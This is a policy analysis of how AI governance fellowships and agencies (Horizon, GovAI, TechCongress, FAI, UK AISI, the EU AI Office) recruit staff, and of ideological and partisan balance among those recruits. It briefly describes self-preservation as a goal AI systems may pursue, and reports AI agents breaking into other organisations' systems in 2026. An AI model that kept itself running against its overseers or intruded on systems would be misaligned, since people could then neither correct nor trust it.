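The published criteria from Horizon, GovAI and IAPS don't mention how likely an applicant thinks a catastrophe is. GovAI comes closest to asking for a belief in its Washington fellowship, which is for people who would devote a career to the AI transition, since few would do that if they didn't expect one. But GovAI also wants these fellows to be comfortable expressing uncertainty and open to feedback, and says it is committed to intellectual diversity. For its applied track in London, it asks only for a serious interest in using one's career to contribute to AI governance. Interviewers can also have preferences that aren't in the published criteria.

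The question about effective altruism measures contact with a movement, which is different from both concern about AI risk and expertise. A retired arms inspector could share all of the movement's worries about AI and still have nothing to say about the movement. The guide includes a sample weak answer from someone who has heard about effective altruism on podcasts and finds it interesting, and describes the answer as generic and superficial. It also includes a strong answer for comparison. Applicants can learn from such examples what to say, which makes questions like this less reliable.

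### How two tests shrink the field

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme. A tenth of them pass a test of expertise and a tenth pass a test of shared views. If experts are as likely as other applicants to share those views, ten of the 100 experts pass both tests, or 1 in 100 applicants.

The number of applicants who pass tests for both concern about AI risk and expertise depends heavily on the correlation between the two results. If the pass rates are p and q, and the correlation is r, the share who pass both is pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)). With both pass rates at 10%, that comes to 1% + 9% × r. Out of 1,000 applicants, 37 pass both tests if the correlation is 0.3, and 100 pass if it is perfect. If experts are less likely than others to be concerned, with a correlation of −0.1, only one applicant passes both.

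If a tenth of applicants passed each test and the results were independent, 1% would pass both. A popular programme could still fill its places. GovAI received 18,000 applications for 81 places in 2025, so 180 people would pass both tests, and it would have to take almost half of them. If it tested only for expertise, it could choose the best 81 out of 1,800, or fewer than one in twenty. A programme for senior lawyers that attracted 200 applicants would have two people left after both tests. *Hiring a couple of lessons* warns effective altruist organisations that even a slight preference for people who share the movement's values or know its background leaves a tiny pool compared with a bank's.

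The correlation between concern about AI risk and expertise probably depends on which kind of expertise a programme tests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

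So a programme that counts knowledge of AI safety as expertise should find a positive correlation between expertise and concern about AI risk, though the survey can't show whether learning the concepts makes people worried or worried people learn the concepts. There is no obvious reason to expect any correlation for experts in congressional procedure or trade law.

The same survey suggests that interviewers should choose their questions carefully. About 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a programme that only asked experts whether they were concerned would exclude few of them. A programme that expected them to know the field's vocabulary might exclude four out of five. The sample is small, and the experts answered before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

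### How uniform opinion is

Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing AI governance staff with outside experts on the size of the risk, so it is hard to say how like-minded the field is. Politico's critics feared that Horizon's fellows would push Washington towards long-term risks, whereas Samin objects that most of them don't care enough about those risks. Both complaints rest on thin evidence. When someone asked what Samin's was based on, the reply was "Talking to many people", only some of whom were at Horizon. Another participant had spoken to one fellow, a couple of years earlier. These anecdotes fit Horizon's statement that it doesn't screen for ideology better than they fit the fears of Politico's critics, but there are too few of them to settle the matter.

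The evidence about the wider AI safety community is better. In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings: close networks and shared jargon help a fairly small group influence policy, but also risk making everyone think alike. The 2026 paper proposes that researchers publish their materials and the results of attempts to find flaws in their work, so that outsiders can challenge it. This would work for a GovAI report but not for a congressional fellow's memo, which only a few colleagues may ever see, so a fellow's own knowledge matters more.

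Groupthink could turn such a risk into bad policy. People in homogeneous groups tend to settle on their shared assumptions too early and ignore alternatives, according to work by Sunstein and Hastie cited in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). The paper's example is the 2008 financial crisis, which nearly every major economic model failed to predict. Economists were clever enough, but they shared assumptions about how stable markets were. In AI policy, the equivalent might be a field that expects danger to come from a few companies with enormous data centres and so writes no rules for anything smaller.

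The paper attributes this to the structure of groups rather than the people in them, and argues that a community can avoid it by rewarding members whose dissent turns out to be right. If so, recruiting like-minded people is riskier in some places than others. A fellow who joins a Senate office works with people who have other priorities and will object. A think tank that hires only people who share its founders' fears may have nobody to object before its reports go to many offices.

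### How hiring managers test for values

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews about hiring, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. The interviews cover AI safety in general, and many of the professionals were readers of the authors' work, so the numbers are only a rough guide to policy jobs.

Five people on the hiring side independently described questions that were meant to assess values but measured familiarity with the community. Candidates did well if they had been to the right events, taken part in known programmes and picked up the vocabulary. One interviewee from a talent-matching organisation had to screen people for "taste, judgment, and unique online presence" without agreed definitions. Nine candidates said they didn't know what employers were looking for. Training programmes can also narrow the pool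 of candidates before anyone applies for a job. Clay (2025) argues in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* that these programmes steer young people towards research careers, which leaves fewer candidates for other important jobs.

Hiring for familiarity can also exclude people that policy work needs. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, wrote in a comment on the article that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. That prejudice is unlikely to help an organisation that wants to influence government.

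Testing for values also teaches candidates to tailor how they present themselves. One interviewee had tried describing the same experience differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about shared values or competence. *Does EA recruitment overly focus on skills* makes the opposite complaint, that recruiters begin with timed skills tests and look at motives late or never. Both complaints could be true of an employer that first rejects people on a timed test and then asks those who pass which conferences they have attended.

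CVs are not a reliable test of expertise either. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This supports using paid work tests, as Horizon and GovAI already do.

A participant in the Horizon discussion thought it nearly useless to ask applicants whether existential risk is important, since almost anyone can say yes. The participant suggested better interview questions. What would the applicant tell a senator who asked what they needed to know about AI? Could the applicant talk to an aide about a well-known essay for 15 minutes without running out of things to say? What would they work on if they could choose anything in the office's technology portfolio? The participant also thought it useful to ask for an applicant's biggest priorities in AI policy.

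Another participant objected that the field had often funded people who said they cared about safety without finding out whether they thought AI might kill everyone. But a question about priorities would reveal this, and the answer would be harder to fake because applicants would have to explain their choice. A well-informed sceptic could also answer it well.

### Telling employers about motives and networks

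In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens, a donor who reviewed dozens of AI policy organisations, criticises people who talk to officials about mundane AI risks but don't mention extinction for fear of looking weird. He thinks they should say what they care about. He argues that honesty favours people whose case is true, whereas anybody can accumulate power. He praises the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that openly wanted the US government to be able to shut down dangerous AI systems.

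Dickens has strong views on who deserves money, and by his own account spent only an hour or two on each organisation. According to a participant in Samin's thread, he put the chance that Horizon does more harm than good at 55%. Dickens wrote there that he had asked Horizon for clarification and received no reply. He also admitted that he had made it obvious which answer he wanted, so Horizon could have given that answer even if it was false.

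A congressional fellow is in a different position from an advocacy group, because offices don't usually ask their staff what they think about human extinction, and people are entitled to some private beliefs. Colleagues may also assume that a fellow who mentions effective altruism holds every opinion associated with it.

Before they start, fellows should tell the office, without being asked, who pays them, where they worked before and whether they hope for another grant from the same donor, since these facts affect how far the office can rely on their advice. They can keep their beliefs to themselves until someone asks or a recommendation depends on them. For example, a fellow who recommends licensing AI developers out of fear of biological weapons should give that reason in the memo, so that a reader who doubts the danger can judge the rest of the argument.

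Public information can still cause trouble when a journalist or a superior finds it. Open Philanthropy's public list of fellows didn't prevent the accusation of covert influence in 2023, and Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI over his time at Anthropic. Even if he never hid it, the people who could remove him learned about it too late. If someone had raised it earlier, he might not have got the job. That risk tempts applicants to say nothing.

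A programme that selects for belief in AI risk makes it harder for its fellows to be candid. If Horizon describes its selection accurately, its fellows can truthfully tell a sceptical chief of staff that they didn't have to hold any particular view of AI risk to get in. A fellow from a programme that required such a view would have to admit it, and many offices would then choose someone else.

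## Whether the people recruited are politically balanced

A fellow's party can matter to a congressional office at least as much as their view of AI risk. Irwin, who reported on Nathaniel Moran's search for an AI fellow, describes committee staff as the usual source of technical knowledge in Congress. They write briefings for the committee's members, and aides in personal offices adapt them to their member's priorities. The majority party hires most committee staff, so a training programme with contacts in only one party can lose most of its access to committees in a single election.

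Elections affect agency jobs too, because political appointees leave with the president and new career officials can also be at risk. In February, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to fire up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, the standards agency that housed the AI Safety Institute. The administration was targeting staff in their probationary period, who have less protection. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, pointed out that probationary staff are disproportionately young and likely to work on newer priorities such as AI, so firing them could have ended the institute. The administration later clarified that it wasn't directing agencies to dismiss probationary staff.

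People also leave in the middle of an administration. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were the main architects of Trump's AI policy, but by June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). An expert whose only White House contact was one of them would have had to find a new one.

Politicians probably also trust advice more when it comes from their own side. This is hard to measure, but people who lobby on AI act as if it were true. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* explains that while Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, conservative groups were the best way to get a message heard. Irwin reports that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to Trump, and they may find it easier to hear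 about those risks from a conservative colleague than from a former Biden official.

### What the placement lists show

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how AI policy staff vote, or compared lists of fellows with records of political donations. An outsider could make the comparison because many fellows' names are public and federal campaign records name larger donors. But it would miss people who don't donate, and those who want to be able to work under either party have a reason not to.

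The best available figures are counts of placements. Of TechCongress's 15 fellows for 2026, eight worked for Democrats and six for Republicans. The other was placed with the House Appropriations Committee, but TechCongress doesn't specify which party's side. The Washington Examiner counted Horizon's congressional placements by party in 2025. For comparison, the American Political Science Association's *Fellowship Placements* (2026) lists the fellows in its congressional programme, which is not about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 fellows and alumni with their jobs, nine of which are in the personal offices of members of Congress.

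| Programme | Democratic offices | Republican offices | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, 2026 | 8 | 6 | Personal offices and committees |
| Horizon, by 2025 | 6 | 9 | Congressional offices |
| APSA, 2025–26 | 17 | 2 | Personal offices only |
| FAI conservative fellowship | 0 | 9 | Personal offices only |

The TechCongress and Horizon splits are close enough to even that chance could explain them, but a split as lopsided as APSA's would happen only about once in 1,400 times if each fellow were equally likely to join either party's office. Perhaps the fellows preferred Democrats, or few Republican offices wanted them; either could lead a programme with nonpartisan rules to serve mostly one party.

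These counts show where fellows work, not what they believe. A Democratic voter can work for a Republican senator for a year and do the job well, though the senator's staff may be less keen to keep them permanently.

The closest thing to a measurement of a recruiting pool's politics is a count of Truman Scholarship winners, who receive a federal award for students planning careers in public service. Kabbany told a House committee in written testimony that editors at the College Fix, a conservative news site, had checked the biographies and LinkedIn profiles of 112 winners from 2015 and 2016. They found ties to Democratic politicians or liberal groups for 42 and to Republicans or conservative organisations for four, and could not place the other 66. The count is old, comes from an outlet that was looking for bias, and does not concern AI. Still, a programme that recruits similar students without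 considering party will probably get few conservatives.

The AI programmes don't appear to publish figures on their applicants' politics. GovAI lists the Heritage Foundation and FAI among the places where people connected with it have worked, but this doesn't show how common such careers are. Claims that the whole field leans left, or that it has become balanced, are based on impressions.

### The conservative complaint

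In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules to their own advantage.) He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Krishnan argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry at losing influence, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He said an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

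Sacks later said his objection was that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which developers would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. He accepted that the company might sincerely believe in this, but thought the regime would protect big companies from new competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog. In March 2026 he also complained that Joe Biden's AI aides had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America connected this with a claim by the investor Marc Andreessen that Biden officials had planned to let two or three large companies run AI under government control.

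Former Biden officials did join Anthropic, the company Sacks disliked, but by the Revolving Door Project's count even more joined OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in 2025 that people were misrepresenting the company's positions, and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should maximise helpful uses and minimise harmful ones. The California law that Anthropic supported that year required transparency from leading developers, a much weaker rule than requiring them to ask permission.

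These arguments are mostly about a company, but Collin Burns's removal from the government's AI testing centre suggests they can affect anyone who has worked there. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official gave no political reason and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Burns's replacement had served in Trump's first administration.

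Conservatives also object to the donors. Fox News listed grants for criminal justice reform that Coefficient Giving made under its old name, including $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which wants alternatives to prison, and $3.3 million to Color of Change, which has campaigned to defund the police. The foundation replied that it stopped this work in 2021 and had also funded the American Conservative Union, whose reform centre it supported when Congress passed the First Step Act, a sentencing and prison law that Trump signed. That is a fair reply, but the conservative group received only $612,000 out of about $130 million, or about 0.5 per cent, so a Republican chief of staff could reasonably conclude that the donor leans left.

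TechCongress faces a milder version of this suspicion. InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site, notes that TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, was legislative director to a Democratic congressman and that its first funding came partly from the Ford Foundation and Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor. Hoffman has invested in Anthropic through his firm. These ties explain why an even split of fellows between Democratic and Republican offices might not satisfy a conservative critic, though they don't show that any fellow gave a senator slanted advice.

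The right is divided on AI, however. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, which is very close to the permissioning that Sacks opposes. The letter came from a group called Humans First. The Washington Examiner investigated the group's links to effective altruism and quoted an accusation that such campaigns hire "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while their donors, staff and agenda remain Democratic. Counting the conservatives in a fellowship would therefore be an incomplete test of its balance. It would also help to know whether conservatives select the fellows, design the training and sit on the board.

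### The progressive complaint

The main progressive complaint is that work on distant dangers crowds out rules against present harms, such as bias and loss of privacy. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, contains the fullest statement of this view. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called talk of catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress has so little patience for technology that it may pass only one important AI law before it moves on, and a law about the wrong danger would use up that chance.

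Progressive critics also suspect that the field is too close to industry. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2023 an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz said any returns from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work, and a foundation spokesman denied that money motivated its funders or grantees. These replies address personal profit, but people who know a company's founders socially may still find its arguments more convincing.

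Sacks and the AI researcher Deborah Raji belong to very different political camps, yet both predict that licensing would entrench the largest AI companies. The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, predicted instead that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies with vast resources and leave smaller ones alone. Both effects are possible, and much depends on how the rules are drafted. A startup that never trains a very large model would escape the rules, but one that wanted to compete with OpenAI would have to pay for lawyers and tests before it had much revenue.

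RAND's spokesman answered the complaint about distant risks by saying that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other problems at the same time. Individual analysts can do both, but a senator has limited time, so Venkatasubramanian's concern about priorities is harder to dismiss. But fewer people can call the danger speculative since AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026.

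The TechCongress placements suggest that the host office's party strongly influences which problems fellows work on. Data privacy appears in the published portfolios of five of the eight fellows with Democrats and none of the six with Republicans. The fellows with Republicans work on subjects such as semiconductors, energy, and AI for national security. A progressive who wants more attention to privacy has good reason to care how many Democratic offices get a fellow, regardless of who funds the fellowship.

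### Programmes for both parties, and for one

A nonpartisan programme takes no party's side, while a bipartisan one deliberately works with both parties and so must recruit people both will accept. Party-specific programmes train or place people for one side. These labels can overlap. For example, TechCongress calls itself "fiercely nonpartisan" but also aims for bipartisan results. On its *About Us* page, it promises to serve both parties' offices equally and reports equal numbers of placements with each party in recent years. It takes no policy positions, refuses corporate money, accepts no more than a quarter of its budget from any one donor, and avoids applicants with narrow agendas.

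Placing equal numbers of fellows with each party is only one way to define balance. Democrats will hold about 60% of House seats in 2027, so an equal split of House fellows would make each Republican office about one and a half times as likely as a Democratic office to get one. That may be a good policy if Republican offices have fewer other sources of AI expertise, but TechCongress would need to justify choosing it.

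Horizon's most visible attempt to reach the right is the AI Innovation and Security Policy Workshop, which it runs with FAI. The 2026 workshop brought people considering AI policy careers to Washington for three days in August and paid for their travel and accommodation. Participants needed no policy experience. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* lists subjects including research funding, export controls, cybersecurity, jobs, and AI's effects on free speech and children online. Outside the sessions, participants could meet hiring managers and hear about vacancies.

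Nearly 90% of the 42 participants in the 2025 workshop said afterwards that they were more excited about a policy career. Some now work at or have ties to the White House science office, the AI testing centre, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute. That is unusually strong access to Republican institutions for a field that conservatives accuse of being left-wing. The organisers don't say how many participants were conservatives, or how many already had such jobs or offers.

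The Foundation for American Innovation's eight-week course for conservatives began as the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and is now the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship, after the term the Trump administration prefers. The summer 2026 class had 20 places. Fellows write a short policy memo with a mentor's help and can receive $1,500 if their employer's ethics office allows it. The listed sessions include one on "Safety & Family" as well as more usual subjects such as chips and labour. The speakers include Alexei Bulazel, who handles cyber policy at the National Security Council.

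Of the 38 people on FAI's list, 15 work in Congress, six of them for committees or subcommittees. Many probably already had those jobs when they applied, so the list is better evidence of whom FAI can attract than of what its course achieves. FAI also wants to find new people. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement" among the projects trainees could take on.

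FAI doesn't claim to be policy-neutral. In March 2026 it launched FAI Action, an advocacy arm for energy and AI policy (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Employers can easily see where it stands, but a Democratic office would be unlikely to take its fellows. Democrats have programmes of their own. The ReNew Democracy Foundation's *THE APPLICATION IS NOW OPEN FOR the 2026 Fellowship* advertised nine months of paid work in centre-left House offices, with no special focus on AI.

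A party-specific programme can teach people how to argue for a policy in terms their side accepts, which may be awkward in a mixed class. But all its graduates can lose influence at the same election. Mixed and party-specific programmes can serve the same office. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, had a 2026 TechCongress fellow working on AI for national security, and FAI lists an AI fellow in his office among its alumni.

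### Super PACs and the standing of staff

Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, have made it harder for policy staff to appear independent. The four largest AI super PACs spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans in the 2026 cycle, according to a New York Times analysis reported by Common Dreams. That is about $1.3 million per Democrat and $600,000 per Republican. One of the four, Leading the Future, opposes strong AI safety rules, and another, Public First Action, is aligned with Anthropic.

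The candidates they backed almost always won, but this is weak evidence of the money's effect, because the groups also backed front-runners. The winners' staff can still come under suspicion. An aide to a member who received $1 million from Leading the Future may honestly think that a safety bill is badly written, yet colleagues could see the aide's memo as a favor to the donor. An aide who supports the bill could face the same suspicion if Public First Action helped their member. TechCongress's ban on corporate money can't protect its fellows from this suspicion, because the ban doesn't cover the host member's campaign.

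No one appears to have measured whether aides lose influence this way, but OpenAI's experience shows how the association spreads. Its president, Greg Brockman, told colleagues that the super PAC he and his wife had given $25 million "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction, and he had no plans to give more. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took this as proof that pressure was working and urged Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires.

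The problem also affects the people likely to write AI policy in the new House. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a five-member party commission on AI. The Lever, an investigative news site, reported that it was full of members who had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. These members' aides may give excellent advice, but will have to show more of their evidence to persuade a sceptic.

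### What the 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The day after the election, Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee advertised for lawyers and professional staff, according to Raw Story's *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout* (2026). Advertisements for jobs with the Science and Armed Services committees followed, with start dates in early 2027.

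A change of majority moves existing jobs from one party to the other. If a committee has 90 staff and the majority hires 60 of them, a switch to Democratic control gives Democrats 30 more posts and Republicans 30 fewer. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Won So Many Seats They Are Scrambling To Find Enough Staff* reports that at least 75 new House Democrats have to set up personal offices from scratch. Meanwhile, the aides of defeated Republicans need new employers. Few of these jobs will be mainly about AI, but each new member will need someone who can handle the subject when it comes up.

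Many of the first vacancies are for investigators and lawyers, because Democrats want to examine the Trump administration quickly. This favours experienced counsel over machine-learning researchers. But the planned investigations cover chip exports, federal agencies' use of AI surveillance, and whether AI companies disclosed safety incidents, so the lawyers will need technical help. Two of TechCongress's 2026 fellows worked on AI for the Democratic minority staff of the Judiciary and Oversight committees, which will become the majority staff in January, so their experience is now more valuable. The six FAI alumni with committee jobs may find their experience less valuable if they are still there and work for Republicans.

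By the end of 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The election will show how many of them can keep those jobs, or find others, when a different party takes power.

When Democrats won the Texas governorship after about three decades out of statewide power, the new governor's transition team received more than 6,000 CVs within days but lacked a network of people who had run a state government. A national programme that stopped training conservatives now because Democrats had won could leave Republicans with a similar shortage of experienced people later. It would also neglect the federal agencies, where Trump will keep making appointments until January 2029.

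Several decisions that affect AI staff won't be final until the new Congress meets in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, party leaders still have to settle committee sizes, chairs and any special committees before the House adopts its rules. As of October, Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Chris Van Hollen, who lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one. A new panel could create specialist jobs, while the existing committees might spread the same work among staff who also cover other subjects.

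It is also unclear how much Democrats will work with Republicans on AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may move ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. She may not need him to pass it in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to persuade four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Many of those members would first ask their own staff whether the bill was any good.

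## Whether Washington's methods work in London, Brussels and other capitals

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 will bring new staff into dozens of congressional offices, and a new US president fills about 4,000 political posts. Elections change far fewer jobs in Britain. When Labour won in 2024, its ministers brought in only about a hundred political advisers, and almost everyone else in the civil service stayed. Labour also kept the AI Safety Institute, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had created the year before, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

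A British training programme therefore has less reason to worry about party balance, but it has fewer places to send people. British MPs and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) employ small, publicly funded teams. They have less say over the first draft of a law than a US senator, because British government departments write nearly all the bills that pass, and only the European Commission can normally propose EU laws. Someone who wants to shape a bill early usually needs a job in a department or the Commission.

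The Commission fills its permanent posts through open competitions. It also hires contract agents for limited terms and offers graduates paid traineeships of about five months. National governments lend it officials, known as seconded national experts, and usually keep paying their salaries. None of these routes is obviously open to someone whose salary comes from an American foundation.

### How the AI Security Institute hires

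AISI, part of the British technology department, tests advanced AI models. The civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, which was too slow for the specialists AISI wanted. These specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring in Britain, can exempt appointments from open competition. After AISI approached it in 2024, the Commission ran a pilot of "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for certain kinds of role if they passed technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored how AISI used the approvals, later raised the department's allowance, and has since offered the scheme to other organisations. The Commission was describing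 its own success, and it doesn't say how long AISI's hiring takes now. The exemptions are also meant to bring in scarce skills for a fixed period, so they won't by themselves give Britain a permanent body of AI specialists.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually pays more than the rest of the civil service. A 2025 advertisement copied by the jobs site Jobijoba offered £145,000 for a senior technical post, made up of £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". In August 2026 AISI was still advertising senior technical work outside the government's standard pay scale for digital jobs. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance, so the pension is less generous than the headline salary suggests.

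The AI Security Institute employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By June 2026 it claimed more than 100 technical staff, but an advertisement for a new director put the total at about 200. The institute may have lost some non-technical staff, or the two totals may count people on loan differently.

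Other parts of the British government have found hiring much harder. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which is in the same department and was supposed to save the civil service money, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, mainly because recruitment was delayed. It had 46 employees that June instead of the promised 70, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025). So AISI's growth probably owes more to its special treatment than to the British system. AISI also has a larger budget, about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

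GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports an argument that ordinary recruitment makes unusual technical talent harder to spot because it hides applicants' names and uses standard interview panels. TechCongress also hides names, but its reviewers look for technical ability, so the problem may be who reads the applications.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, but its leadership changed a good deal in 2026. In June, it had an interim director, and Geoffrey Irving, who had left Google DeepMind to join, was still chief scientist. Its careers page now calls Irving a former chief scientist, and in October it was looking for a research director. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and also security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's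 *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Several AISI employees had gone on sick leave with stress, and the pace of testing unreleased models had hurt morale, according to a Financial Times report cited in Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. This doesn't show how many people left, but a testing institute can lose much of its expertise when only a few experienced people go, and fast hiring doesn't replace their knowledge.

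### Who can apply in London and Brussels

The table compares AISI's two kinds of post with the contract jobs that the EU's AI Office advertised for 2027. It draws on the AI Security Institute's *Careers* and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

| | AISI, technical | AISI, non-technical | EU AI Office, contract posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Almost any, with visa sponsorship | Commonwealth citizens, people settled in Britain and some others | An EU member state |
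| Selection | CV, short statement, one or two skills tests, two to four interviews | CV, two to four interviews, sometimes a task | Registration, a multiple-choice test, interview |
| Other conditions | Vetting for some roles | Vetting for some roles | Two EU languages |

Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads AISI's red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. He chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a republished New York Times report. A newly arrived American would probably not be eligible for a junior policy job in the same building. In Washington, TechCongress and most federal agencies would turn away a British engineer with Davies's skills.

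Vetting restricts foreign recruits more than the nationality rules do. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten or more. An engineer who moved to London in the autumn of 2026 could immediately start work that needs no vetting, but might have to wait until 2028 for ordinary clearance and 2036 for the highest level. By then, their knowledge of today's models would be out of date. AISI can therefore hire foreign experts to test a model, but may not be able to share intelligence with them about who is likely to misuse it.

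### Courses and research posts in London

British programmes train newcomers much as American ones do. The London AI Policy Accelerator runs for nine weeks, part-time and in person. Participants attend weekly lectures and workshops and work in teams on a supervised research project about the most advanced AI. They receive £600 and their travel costs, and some may get an internship afterwards. *AI Policy Accelerator 2026*, a listing whose text is labelled AI-generated, says the programme has no strict entry requirements but particularly suits students about to graduate. The stipend is enough for people who already live near London but too small for those who would have to move there.

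ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London run research fellowships, as GovAI does. ERA highlights 27 of its alumni. Three work at AISI and one at its American counterpart, while most of the rest are at research organisations, including GovAI and RAND. ERA chose which alumni to list, but the list shows that research experience can lead to a government job testing AI without a placement in a legislature first.

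Research fellowships transfer well from Washington because they need a supervisor, a desk and a good question, and no minister or MP has to agree to take anyone. GovAI runs its three-month fellowship in both Washington and London. The research skill it teaches also suits AISI, which assesses technical applicants through tests and work they can show.

Nobody seems to have built a British equivalent of TechCongress. The executive accepts some outsiders on loan, and GovAI has sent research scholars to the technology department. But lending an official a researcher for a defined project is different from having a donor pay an MP's regular adviser.

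### Staffing the EU's AI Office

The Commission created its AI Office in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to demand documents and access to the most advanced models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. AISI has no comparable law to enforce, so the AI Office needs lawyers and investigators as well as people who can test models.

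The EU AI Office has struggled to find staff. Transformer reported that it had just over 125 staff in the autumn of 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a Commission official who put the number at about 145 in August 2026, so the office seems to have still been short of its target eight months after the deadline. Reports put the unit that supervises the most powerful models at between 35 and about 40 people. AP (2026) described 38 people as additional staff, but the other reports suggest this was roughly the size of the whole unit.

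The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and the head of the whole AI Office ran it in the meantime. In January 2026, after a year and a half, the Commission appointed one of its own career officials, Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming prices. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays Politico. He may still run the unit well. Supporters of recruiting experienced officials would argue that someone who knows how the Commission reaches decisions could be more useful at the top than another specialist.

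Pay is the usual explanation. EU posts in Brussels advertised in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, while AISI's £145,000 package was worth about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. But EU staff pay very little tax, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller than it looks. The top Brussels salary would also be respectable for most research jobs in Europe.

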